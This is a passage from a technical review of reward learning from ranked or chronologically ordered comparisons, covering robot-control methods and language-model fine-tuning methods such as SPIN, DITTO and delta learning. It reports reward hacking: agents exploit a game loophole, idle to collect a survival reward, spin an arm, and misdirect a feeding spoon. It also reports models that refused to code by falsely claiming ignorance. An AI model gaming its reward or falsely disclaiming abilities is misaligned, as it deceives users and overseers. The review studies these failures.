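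D-REX had a similar problem at first. Its learned reward function often gave a small reward for being alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of complete inactivity for each game and ranking them last. This fix is sensible, but it relies on a person knowing that inactivity is bad in these games, so the ranking was no longer fully automatic.

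Pong was the only task where D-REX did worse than the best demonstration. It lost by an average of 9.5 points, while the demonstrator won by 3.7 and the cloned policy by 8.6. Brown and colleagues had already seen T-REX learn to prefer long games of Pong that ended without a clear winner. Among weak players, a longer game is a reasonable sign of quality, because better players take longer to lose. But very strong players win quickly, so the pattern reverses just as performance passes that of the demonstrations. The same preference for long games may explain D-REX's failure, especially since the constant reward also led to losses.

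On the game Q*bert, D-REX scored 22,544 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The best demonstration scored 850. T-REX also scored far above its demonstrations, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the game's pyramid. None of the demonstrations contained that trick, and T-REX's learned reward predicted the true score poorly. T-REX's high score was therefore partly luck, and is weak evidence that the ranking taught the reward model how to play well.

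### Whether the amount of noise matters

D-REX treats a comparison between 5 and 40 percent noise the same as one between 5 and 95 percent. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argued that this discards useful information. Their method, SSRR, begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a rough reward by learning to distinguish the demonstrations from a policy's behavior. SSRR injects noise into that policy, uses the rough reward to estimate how performance falls as noise increases, and fits a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve) to the estimates. A network then learns to give each recording the total reward that the curve assigns to its noise level.

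The reward learned with SSRR had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis. Its returns were 32 percent faster than the human demonstrator's and had 40 percent more topspin.

SSRR also replaced D-REX's cloned policy with one from AIRL, so these results do not show that the sigmoid was responsible. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the curve separately in *Aux-AIRL*. They replaced the sigmoid with straight lines, quadratic curves and exponential curves, which worked about as well. On HalfCheetah, hand-picked curves did no worse than fitted ones, and a hand-picked straight line gave the highest average return, 4,947, compared with 1,085 for the demonstrations. When they removed the noise curve and trained the final network on AIRL's rough reward instead,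 HalfCheetah's return was negative in all three runs, and Hopper's did not improve on its demonstrations.

Cui and colleagues concluded that only the direction, "noisier is worse", matters. This supports using a plain ordering, but their data cannot rule out that the amount of noise is also useful, because they had only three runs per curve and the runs differed very widely.

Their appendix also includes a case where a learned reward's correlation with the true reward, measured on existing recordings, evidently did not predict what a policy would do when it optimized the learned reward. With the exponential curve on HalfCheetah, the three learned rewards had correlations of 0.953, 0.948 and 0.956 with the true reward, but the policies trained on them had returns of 2,237, −486 and −322, respectively.

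The later paper *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) kept D-REX's ranking but added a measure of how far apart the noisy policies were. Its method assumes that a greater distance means a greater difference in return, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. The assumption is plausible for noise but would be riskier for checkpoints, because a policy that collapses can move far from its predecessor while getting worse.

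Noise has other limits as a source of bad examples. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, noted that a random action does little harm while a robot is idle and much more during a maneuver. Adding noise also cannot produce behavior worse than random. A HalfCheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, whereas a worse policy would run backward.

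They tried to produce worse policies more systematically by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a heavier penalty on network weights. On HalfCheetah, the ranking by network size led to a return of 4,968 and the ranking by weight penalty to 8,022, compared with 2,853 for SSRR. On Ant, all three rankings led to returns of about 950, well below the demonstrations, while SSRR reached 3,944. The weight penalty had not produced the intended order. Policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, but the one trained with a penalty of 10 acted randomly. A seemingly obvious ordering can therefore be wrong in the middle, and checking only its two ends would not reveal the error.

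### Correct labels that produce a bad reward

In Ant's second stage and in Hero, T-REX failed even with the true ranking. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They made recordings by injecting noise into an expert policy, as D-REX does with a cloned one, but labeled the pairs with the true reward. Their three tasks were touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

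With 52,326 pairs, the reward models ranked fresh pairs almost perfectly, and the policies trained on them were mostly terrible:

| Task | Accuracy on fresh pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for these bad policies than for good ones, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the recordings, and the reward model had learned to assign higher reward to faster movement. None of the recordings showed an arm spinning that fast, so there were no labels to correct this error.

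Joint speed is an example of a distractor feature, an input to the network that has no influence on the true reward. Tien and colleagues removed such features from Reacher a few at a time, and performance improved with almost every removal. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the model misused a feature that mattered. Nearly every recording showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a short distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

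A chronological ranking would be vulnerable to the same problem because many features drift as a policy trains. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a simple example in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to its goal and stops there, calm water perfectly predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water wherever the agent is. If later checkpoints reach the goal more often, chronological labels will favor calm water too. Choosing the most informative comparisons and building a complete ranking from them raised the average return on the basic version of this task from 12.9 to 18.1, but the improvement was only weakly significant.

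One simulated labeler in the experiments by Tien and colleagues followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes preferred the worse of two similar recordings. In the cases they counted, fewer than 3 percent of its labels were wrong. Accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the policies performed much worse than with perfect labels. Adding more pairs with the same share of errors seemed to reduce performance further.

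This is hard to reconcile with the 15 percent that T-REX tolerated, or with the theory that random errors average out. Part of the explanation is that the theory applies to pairs like those in the training data, whereas reinforcement learning takes a policy into situations that no pair covered. Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that is zero when they are equivalent. In the feeding task, on the kind of data used for training, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from perfect labels (0.165). In situations that came up during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from noisy labels was farther away (0.164, compared with 0.130).

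The tasks differ too. When Tien and colleagues tested HalfCheetah, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once they used at least 7,140 pairs. HalfCheetah's reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is included in the network's input. Cui and colleagues similarly say of their own tests that a task that amounts to "running faster" is easy to extrapolate. The success of T-REX and D-REX on such robots is therefore weak evidence about how they would perform on tasks that require meeting several conditions at once.

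Making the recordings from checkpoints instead of noise would probably not have solved the problem. Tien and colleagues compared the two sources on Reacher, and noise did as well or better. They also tried penalizing policies for leaving the range of the recordings, but performance got worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty. Repeatedly labeling the new policy's behavior and retraining the reward model did not solve the problem either, although a person watching the spinning arm would have noticed the failure immediately.

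### What the known reward contributes

When the true reward is known, researchers can tell whether errors come from bad labels or from bad reward learning. They can replace a chronological ranking with a perfect one and keep everything else the same, as in Ant's second stage, or supply perfect labels and look for the remaining errors, as Tien and colleagues did. Doing this with human preferences would require a huge number of judgments, which would themselves contain errors.

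But these experiments also relied on the true reward in ways that would not be possible elsewhere. Most importantly, the training run behind T-REX's recordings used PPO to optimize the true reward, so a chronological label could be wrong only because of setbacks or luck. None of the experiments ranked checkpoints from a run with a flawed reward, such as a chatbot's training against an unreliable judge model, so they did not test the kind of systematic error that is most worrying for language models.

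The true reward also influenced which results were reported. For D-REX, Brown and colleagues chose demonstrators that were clearly better than random play but clearly worse than a fully trained agent, which left room for improvement. They trained three policies on each task and reported the one with the highest true return. If the returns of such policies are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Cui and colleagues point out that the reported SSRR policies came from whichever of five reward models correlated best with the true reward. A developer who didn't know the true reward would have to pick a policy blindly or ask people to compare several.

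Treating a game's score as the true reward also hides disagreements about what counts as good play. Measured by score, the Q*bert loophole is D-REX's greatest success, but someone who wanted an agent to play the game as its designers intended would call it a failure.

### Temporal order within a single recording

Recent work in robotics mostly uses another form of chronology, the order of moments within one successful recording. In a video of a robot closing a drawer, the drawer is usually closer to shut in later frames. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes several methods that use time within a demonstration to measure progress. The resulting reward can guide a robot at every step instead of only when it finishes.

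*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns such a reward from videos, without a record of the robot's actions, by predicting how far apart in time two frames are. Policies trained on this reward did better than policies trained on hand-designed rewards for the same simulated tasks. This is stronger evidence than a high correlation because it is based on the policies' performance. The method has trouble with tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion, where similar-looking frames can come from very different points in the task.

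The order of frames can be wrong for much the same reasons as the order of checkpoints. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) points out that a demonstrator may hesitate, overshoot or make unnecessary corrections, so a later frame can show the robot physically farther from success. The paper therefore connects moments from the demonstrations in a graph and measures progress by the shortest path to the goal, so a detour does not count as progress just because it took time.

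Successful recordings also contain few examples of failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes several ways to add them. One method repeats or reverses some frames to show progress stalling or falling, another uses preferences around moments when the robot had to retry, and a third simulates failures and recoveries. A chronological ranking of checkpoints already includes many failures from early in training, but it lacks examples of the strange behavior that appears when a policy exploits a faulty reward, such as the spinning arm in Reacher.

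Methods that do not rely on time alone can also use real failures. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes one, Robometer, which combines progress labels from the timing of expert demonstrations with predictions of success and preferences between whole trajectories. Event2Reward's own method uses events in the task to relate moments of the same trajectory, and trains its progress estimates on those relations.

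## Language model experiments that prefer later outputs to earlier ones

Brown and colleagues' simulated robots learned to move faster from recordings ranked only by when they were made. Few language model experiments test chronology alone. Most also use example answers or a judge model, either of which could explain the improvement.

### Example answers preferred to the model's own

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the oldest of these methods, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). SPIN starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, or training to imitate a set of example answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and a loss like DPO's then trains it to prefer the example answer to its own. The process repeats with the newly trained model. SPIN needs no judge because the label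 depends only on where each text came from.

SPIN never ranks one checkpoint above another, so its labels are not strictly chronological. But the rejected answer always comes from a past version of the model, and the theory of SPIN shows what such a label can teach. With unlimited data, each round changes the model's probabilities by the rule

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × [ p_data(answer) / p_old(answer) ]^(1/λ),

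where p_data is the distribution of example answers and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the old model. If λ is 2, each round halves the remaining difference in log-probability between the model and the examples, apart from a constant for each prompt. The changes therefore get smaller every round, and they stop once the model's answers match the examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the examples put a ceiling on performance.

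SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and each later round added less. Further supervised fine-tuning on the original data added less than 1 point. SPIN's first round roughly matched DPO training on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

That is a good result for a method without a judge. However, the example answers, which the paper describes as human data, came from Ultrachat200k, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from imitating a stronger model more closely.

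### DITTO's ranking of demonstrations and checkpoints

DITTO adds chronological labels to this scheme, ranking the user's demonstrations first and then the checkpoints' answers from latest to earliest. The earliest checkpoint is the model after brief fine-tuning on the demonstrations. In each later round, the model writes several new answers to every demonstration's prompt and is trained with DPO on the resulting pairs.

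In 70 percent of the training pairs, the demonstration is labeled better than an answer from the current checkpoint. In 20 percent, it is labeled better than an answer from an older checkpoint. The remaining 10 percent compare answers from two checkpoints, and only these labels depend on the model having improved. If half of these labels were wrong and the demonstrations were always better, 5 percent of all labels would be wrong.

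The main DITTO experiment covered 20 writers, with seven training texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like another text by the same writer. DITTO won 77 percent of its comparisons, supervised fine-tuning 65 percent and SPIN 57 percent. In a separate study, 16 people compared emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69 percent of the time and supervised fine-tuning 56 percent, so the advantage does not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge.

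*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* also reports what happened when the developers changed one part of DITTO at a time, using the emails and blog posts of ten writers:

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 70.1% |
| No pairs between checkpoints | 68.1% |
| No pairs between demonstrations and older checkpoints | 63.6% |
| All rejected answers sampled at the start | 57.3% |
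| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

The chronological labels added only 2 points. In the main test on the same writers, DITTO's average had a standard error of 2.3 points, so this difference could easily be chance. Sampling fresh answers during training and keeping old ones to compare with the demonstrations both mattered much more. The demonstrations were evidently the main source of improvement. But the small effect is weak evidence against chronological labels, because they made up only a tenth of the pairs.

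Later rounds were not always better. Performance dropped by about 3 percent in the second round before rising again, and it declined after more than six rounds. Labels that preferred the second round's answers to the first's were therefore probably wrong slightly more often than right, as judged by GPT-4.

The improvement was also narrow. Some models trained with DITTO refused to write programs and answered that they had no idea how to code. A later checkpoint may be better at writing emails in the user's style but worse at programming, so checkpoint order is a reliable preference label only for prompts similar to the demonstrations.

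One of DITTO's developers also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference labels by writing four demonstrations and labeling 500 pairs of model outputs. DPO on the 500 pairs did not match DITTO, even when the outputs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The data came from only one person, but the result suggests that a few good examples can help more than hundreds of comparisons between mediocre outputs.

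### Adding the initial model to each comparison

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran a clearer test of chronological labels. Their method, T-SPIN, ranks an example answer y above the current model's answer y′, and y′ above the initial model's answer y₀. Its loss is

−log σ( log π(y) − log π(y′) ) − 0.1 × log σ( log π(y′) − log π(y₀) ),

where π is the model in training. The first term is a comparison with the example, as in SPIN. The second is a chronological label, and no judge checks either of them. T-SPIN also drops the reference model that SPIN and DPO use.

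Wang, Sun and colleagues used 50,000 example answers to train the same 7-billion-parameter model that Chen, Deng and colleagues used. Before this training, the model averaged 38.56 on ten benchmarks. The table gives the average after each round, including for a version of T-SPIN without the chronological term. The two versions of T-SPIN are identical in round 0, when the current model is still the initial one.

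| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without chronological labels | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 1 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 2 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 3 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 4 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

Chronological labels raised T-SPIN's average score by 3.1 points in round 1 and 1.7 points in round 4. This is much better evidence for the labels than DITTO's ablation, because T-SPIN uses a chronological label in every comparison and was ahead in every round after the first. But nearly half of the final advantage came from IFEval, an instruction-following test on which T-SPIN scored 31.1 with the labels and 23.2 without them. On two common-sense tests, T-SPIN did slightly better without them.

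Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the first comparison provides a weaker signal as the model's answers become more like the examples. If an example and the model's answer are identical, SPIN's loss is constant and can't guide training. The initial model's answers don't change during training, so the second comparison continues to provide a signal.

This account is plausible but incomplete. Even a model that matches the examples perfectly will usually write a different answer from the one in the data. For such pairs, the reference model makes SPIN's loss lowest on average when the model stays as it is. T-SPIN has no reference model, so the first term of its loss would be lowest if the model gave every possible answer the same probability, which would ruin the model. The chronological term counteracts this by keeping the current model's answers more probable than the initial model's,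 so it may have helped partly by correcting a weakness that T-SPIN had introduced. But Wang and colleagues found that T-SPIN did worse when they put the reference model back, so removing it cannot have done much harm overall.

Removing the chronological labels does not show whether their direction mattered. Labeling the same pairs at random would help separate the effect of the chronological order from the effect of adding a second term to the loss.

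### A reward model trained only on chronological labels

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, trained a reward model on chronological labels alone. They had GPT-4 answer prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of human-labeled dialogues, and fine-tuned a small language model on those answers. They then trained the reward model to prefer the fine-tuned model's outputs to the initial model's. For comparison, they trained a second reward model to prefer GPT-4's answers to the initial model's, a third to prefer GPT-4's answers to the fine-tuned model's, and a fourth on human preferences.

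Each reward model then picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. When other, publicly available reward models scored these picks, the reward model trained on chronological labels did at least as well as the one trained on human preferences, and better than the two that had learned directly from GPT-4's answers.

GPT-4's answers were less useful as the preferred outputs than a small model's imitations of them. Sun and van der Schaar explain that GPT-4 and the small model differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as verb choice and formatting. A reward model can get nearly every label right by recognizing which model wrote the text, but this doesn't help when all the candidates come from the fine-tuned model. Chronological labels have an advantage over labels that compare different writers because two checkpoints of one model share most of their traits, so the differences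 between them are more likely to reflect what the model learned in fine-tuning.

GPT-4 also judged the selected answers. On harmlessness prompts, the chronological reward model's choices won 42 percent of comparisons with the human-trained reward model's choices and lost 23 percent. On helpfulness prompts, they won 32 percent and lost 38 percent. The rest were ties. Both reward models' choices clearly beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers.

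The comparison somewhat favored the chronological labels. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and later served as the judge, and it may prefer answers that resemble its own. The chronological pairs also included answers from the same model that produced the candidates, while the human labels were for answers from other language models. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn something useful from chronological labels, at least when the model was trained on good demonstrations between the two checkpoints.

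### Chosen and rejected outputs that grow alike

Some methods replace the example answers with a judge. In Self-Rewarding training, a language model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them itself. DPO then trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that these two answers become more alike over successive rounds. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap between their scores from a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine.

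Both answers come from the same model, so as the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers less varied. The consequence for DPO follows from its gradient, which has the form

−β (1 − σ(d)) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ],

where d is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. The developers of Temporal Self-Rewarding proved that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If the representations converge, the bracket approaches zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from the pair.

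They describe this as a collapse of training, but the model kept improving. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.0 percent after the first round to 15.7, 17.1 and then 19.7 percent in later rounds.

A smaller gap also makes labels less accurate. Suppose the random error in the difference between two of the judge's scores has a standard deviation of half the original quality gap. The judge would rank about 98 percent of pairs correctly at the original gap, but about 59 percent once the gap had shrunk to a ninth of that size.

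Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers in two stages. In the first stage, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The chosen answer is the current model's best, and the rejected answer is the worst of the 14. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. In the second stage, this future model writes seven more answers, and its best one becomes the chosen answer if it outscores the current model's best. The rejected answer stays the same. A second round of DPO, again starting from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

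Chronology determines which models contribute candidates in this method, but the judge chooses among them, so no label depends on time alone, and both answers in a pair can come from the current model. Having more candidates also widens the score gap, even if the older model's answers are no worse. If all the scores followed the same normal distribution, the expected gap between the best of seven answers and the worst of 14 would be 13 percent wider than between the best and worst of seven. Drawing all 14 from the current model would show how much of the benefit comes from using an older model.

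*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* includes an ablation for the 8-billion-parameter model. The complete method trains two models per round, which doubles the work, so it ran for only two rounds while the other versions ran for four. The table gives each version's best results on AlpacaEval 2, with the second column adjusted for answer length.

| Version | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
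|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| Self-Rewarding | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| With the past model | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| With the past and future models | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Letting the model judge its own answers raised the win rate the most, by 13.7 points. Candidates from the past model added 9.4 more, and those from the future model just 0.4. With win rates adjusted for length, the past model added 5.8 points and the future model 2.2, so some of the past model's contribution seems to come from longer answers.

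The past model probably matters more because its answers stay weak, while the future model is only one training step ahead of the current one. The future model speeds up learning. After two rounds, the complete method reached 29.4 percent, against 19.7 percent for the version with only the past model, but its advantage nearly disappears once both have used the same number of training steps.

On AlpacaEval 2, the method outperformed ordinary Self-Rewarding by 18 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but by less than 1 point with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

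The same experiments suggest that example answers are not always enough. SPIN, using answers from two public datasets, reached a win rate of 6.8 percent, less than one percentage point above the fine-tuned starting model. This is probably because the answers were not much better than what the model could already write, which would leave SPIN little to learn.

Replacing the model's own judgments with those of a stronger 13-billion-parameter judge improved both Self-Rewarding and the temporal version. A 6-billion-parameter judge gave results similar to self-judging. The temporal version outperformed Self-Rewarding with all three judges, so the benefit of adding a past model is not specific to one judge. However, the temporal version's developers note that it stops working if Self-Rewarding produces no improvement.

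### What an order adds to the training that produced it

A ranking of checkpoints contains no facts about good answers that were not already available to the run. In an ideal case, it only continues the training in the same direction. Suppose a run turns an initial model π₀ into the best possible policy for reward r and penalty strength β, so that chronological labels recover r/β. Training the later model on this recovered reward, with penalty strength β′, gives

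π_new ∝ π₀ e^( (r/β)(1 + 1/β′) ).

If β′ is 1, the result is exactly what the original run would have produced with half the penalty. If the original reward scored long answers too highly, the second run favors them even more.

Real training falls short of this ideal, so the order of checkpoints may be useful. A model fine-tuned on a limited set of examples may have learned something general but not yet apply it consistently to other prompts. The difference between its earlier and later checkpoints can then serve as a reward on prompts that have no example answers.

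Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, tested this idea. They fine-tuned a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, on example answers and defined the reward of any answer as

log[ π_fine-tuned(answer) / π_pretrained(answer) ].

A reward model would learn this score from unlimited chronological labels on those two checkpoints, so the experiment needed neither pairs nor a judge. It then used reinforcement learning with this score as the reward, on prompts from a different dataset.

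The model's average across four kinds of test was 21.8 before fine-tuning, 30.0 after it and 32.4 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning for six passes through the examples instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, probably because the model overfitted. Using the difference between checkpoints on new prompts therefore worked much better than continuing to imitate the same answers. The improvement was mostly in conversation and following instructions, while the school mathematics score rose only from 46.5 to 46.9.

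Zhang and colleagues also trained a Llama model by reinforcement learning with a publicly available reward model that had been trained on preference data. The Llama model scored 30.2 percent on the strict version of IFEval, compared with 37.4 percent when the reward was based on checkpoints.

Subtracting the earlier model's log-probability is essential to this reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simpler case in which the reward for an answer is its current log-probability under the model. Suppose a stock reply has a probability of 10 percent both before and after fine-tuning, while a more specific answer rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The simpler reward is higher for the stock reply, which is ten times as likely after fine-tuning. The reward based on two checkpoints is 0 for the stock reply, whose probability did not change, and 2.3 for the specific answer, whose probability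 rose tenfold.

Whether that answer deserves the higher reward depends on the examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward generalizes less well if the example answers are poor or the model has overfitted to them. A small pretrained model can also limit generalization, because it may not apply what it learned to unfamiliar prompts.

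## Language model experiments that order pairs by model size or corruption

Two checkpoints of the same model write similarly, so pairs of their outputs often differ only slightly in quality. Pairing a large model's output with a small model's, or a sound text with a corrupted copy, can make the difference much larger, which usually makes the labels more accurate. But two models' outputs also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and a model trained on the pairs can learn those differences instead.

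### Early pairs ranked by size and prompt

In 2023, training became unstable when Kim and colleagues used unfiltered pairs labeled by model size. They combined three rules to rank responses: larger models beat smaller ones, more example dialogues in the prompt beat fewer, and better examples beat worse ones. Five versions of Llama answered each of 10,000 prompts. The top-ranked version had 30 billion parameters and was prompted with three carefully written examples, while the bottom-ranked version had 7 billion parameters and one ordinary example.

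Two filters then removed doubtful pairs. The first dropped pairs whose preferred answer contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or was both shorter than the rejected answer and short for the prompt. The second kept a pair only if a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange also scored the preferred answer higher. Users of that site vote on answers, so this filter brought human judgments into the dataset. The final dataset had 13,000 pairs, although five answers per prompt could have supplied 100,000.

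A reward model trained on the filtered pairs chose the right answer in 76 percent of 221 test comparisons of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. People preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter chatbot to Alpaca, a model of the same size trained to imitate an OpenAI model, 55 percent of the time. The length rule can only remove pairs that favor the shorter answer, so it must have tilted the labels somewhat toward longer answers, although Kim and colleagues believed it avoided that bias.

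### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues dropped the filters and asked how weak the answers in a pair can be. According to their *delta learning hypothesis*, a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, although imitating the weak answer would make the model worse. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers.

For their first test, they took a popular set of preference pairs and removed every answer from models that roughly matched or exceeded the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in strength. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

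The bold-heading experiment made the same comparison. DPO on pairs that ranked answers with three headings above answers with two raised the model's average number of headings from 5.9 to 81.1. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

Geng and colleagues then tested pairs with real differences in quality. The 8-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models both answered 50,000 prompts, and the larger model trained on the pairs, with its own answers marked as preferred. This meant that no preferred answer was better than what the larger model could already write.

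| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers preferred to the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |

A gain of 0.4 points is small enough to be luck, but it is more convincing because scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks and reversing the labels lowered the average.

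### Matching a recipe that uses a strong judge

The larger test started from Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Its developers had collected answers from many strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the pairs scored by GPT-4o with pairs from much smaller models, labeled by model size.

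| Preference pairs | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | 63.0 |

Training on the best size-labeled pairs worked as well as training on the judged pairs, and generating their preferred answers took about 6 percent as much computation. The trained model scored well above both its starting point and the Qwen model that generated those answers, which averaged 57.5. Training OLMo 2 7B on pairs from the same two Qwen models raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for training on its own judged data.

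To find out what makes a good pair of models, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance after DPO improved as the average rating gap between the two models' answers widened to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought little further improvement. The quality of the preferred answers mattered less once they were about as good as the starting model's own. DPO that used the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones outperformed supervised fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers.

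Two datasets made the trained model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model. The rejected answers came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one dataset and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are far better than the trained model's own, because DPO then suppresses good behavior.

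When GPT-4o relabeled the best dataset, it agreed with the size labels on 80.5 percent of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average score than training on the size labels (62.9 versus 63.4), but a higher score on a test of truthfulness (62.4 versus 57.7). If GPT-4o was usually right where the two disagreed, nearly 20 percent of the size labels were wrong, yet this did not lower the average score. That would fit the theory of random errors, but GPT-4o's judgments only approximate those of human readers.

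### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning works in logistic regression. Here a model is a list of d weights. It multiplies each of d input numbers by its weight, adds up the results, and answers 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the right answers come from an ideal list of weights, θ*. A model's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its weights and θ*:

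accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°.

A model at a right angle to θ* is right half the time, and one that is 80 percent accurate lies 36 degrees away.

A student, θ₀, learns from a stronger teacher, θ_c, and a weaker one, θ_r. For each input, training raises the probability that the student gives the stronger teacher's answer and lowers the probability that it gives the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student's weights move in the direction

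v = θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖.

The stronger teacher is closer to θ*, so v points partly toward θ* even if both teachers are poor. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. Writing α for the cosine of each model's angle with θ*, the student improves at first if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0,

where the overlap is positive when the error part of v points the same way as the student's own errors. The theorem states that if κ is positive and d is large enough, training with suitable step sizes and a suitable stopping point will very probably improve the student.

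If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap is usually close to zero when the number of dimensions, d, is large. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80 percent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 percent accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. They can do so even with quite inaccurate labels, since the stronger teacher in this example is right on only about 61 percent of the inputs where the two disagree.

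The possible improvement is tiny, however. If all three models' errors are at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2 percent. Training about twice as far brings it back to 80 percent, and training indefinitely lowers it to 57 percent, which is worse than either teacher. The proof therefore explains why weak teachers can provide a useful training direction, but it doesn't explain the 6-point rise in Tülu's average.

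The assumption of random errors is also doubtful for language models, which learn from similar text and share many tendencies. If the student is already too wordy and the larger teacher is wordier than the smaller one, the overlap is positive, and adding dimensions doesn't remove it.

### Adoption in later open models

At least two later projects labeled pairs by model size, with a much wider gap between the models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) documents an open 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or reason at length first. To train the reasoning mode, Hugging Face labeled answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as preferred over those from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Scores improved in mathematics, science, coding and chat, but Hugging Face did not report how these pairs compared with an alternative.

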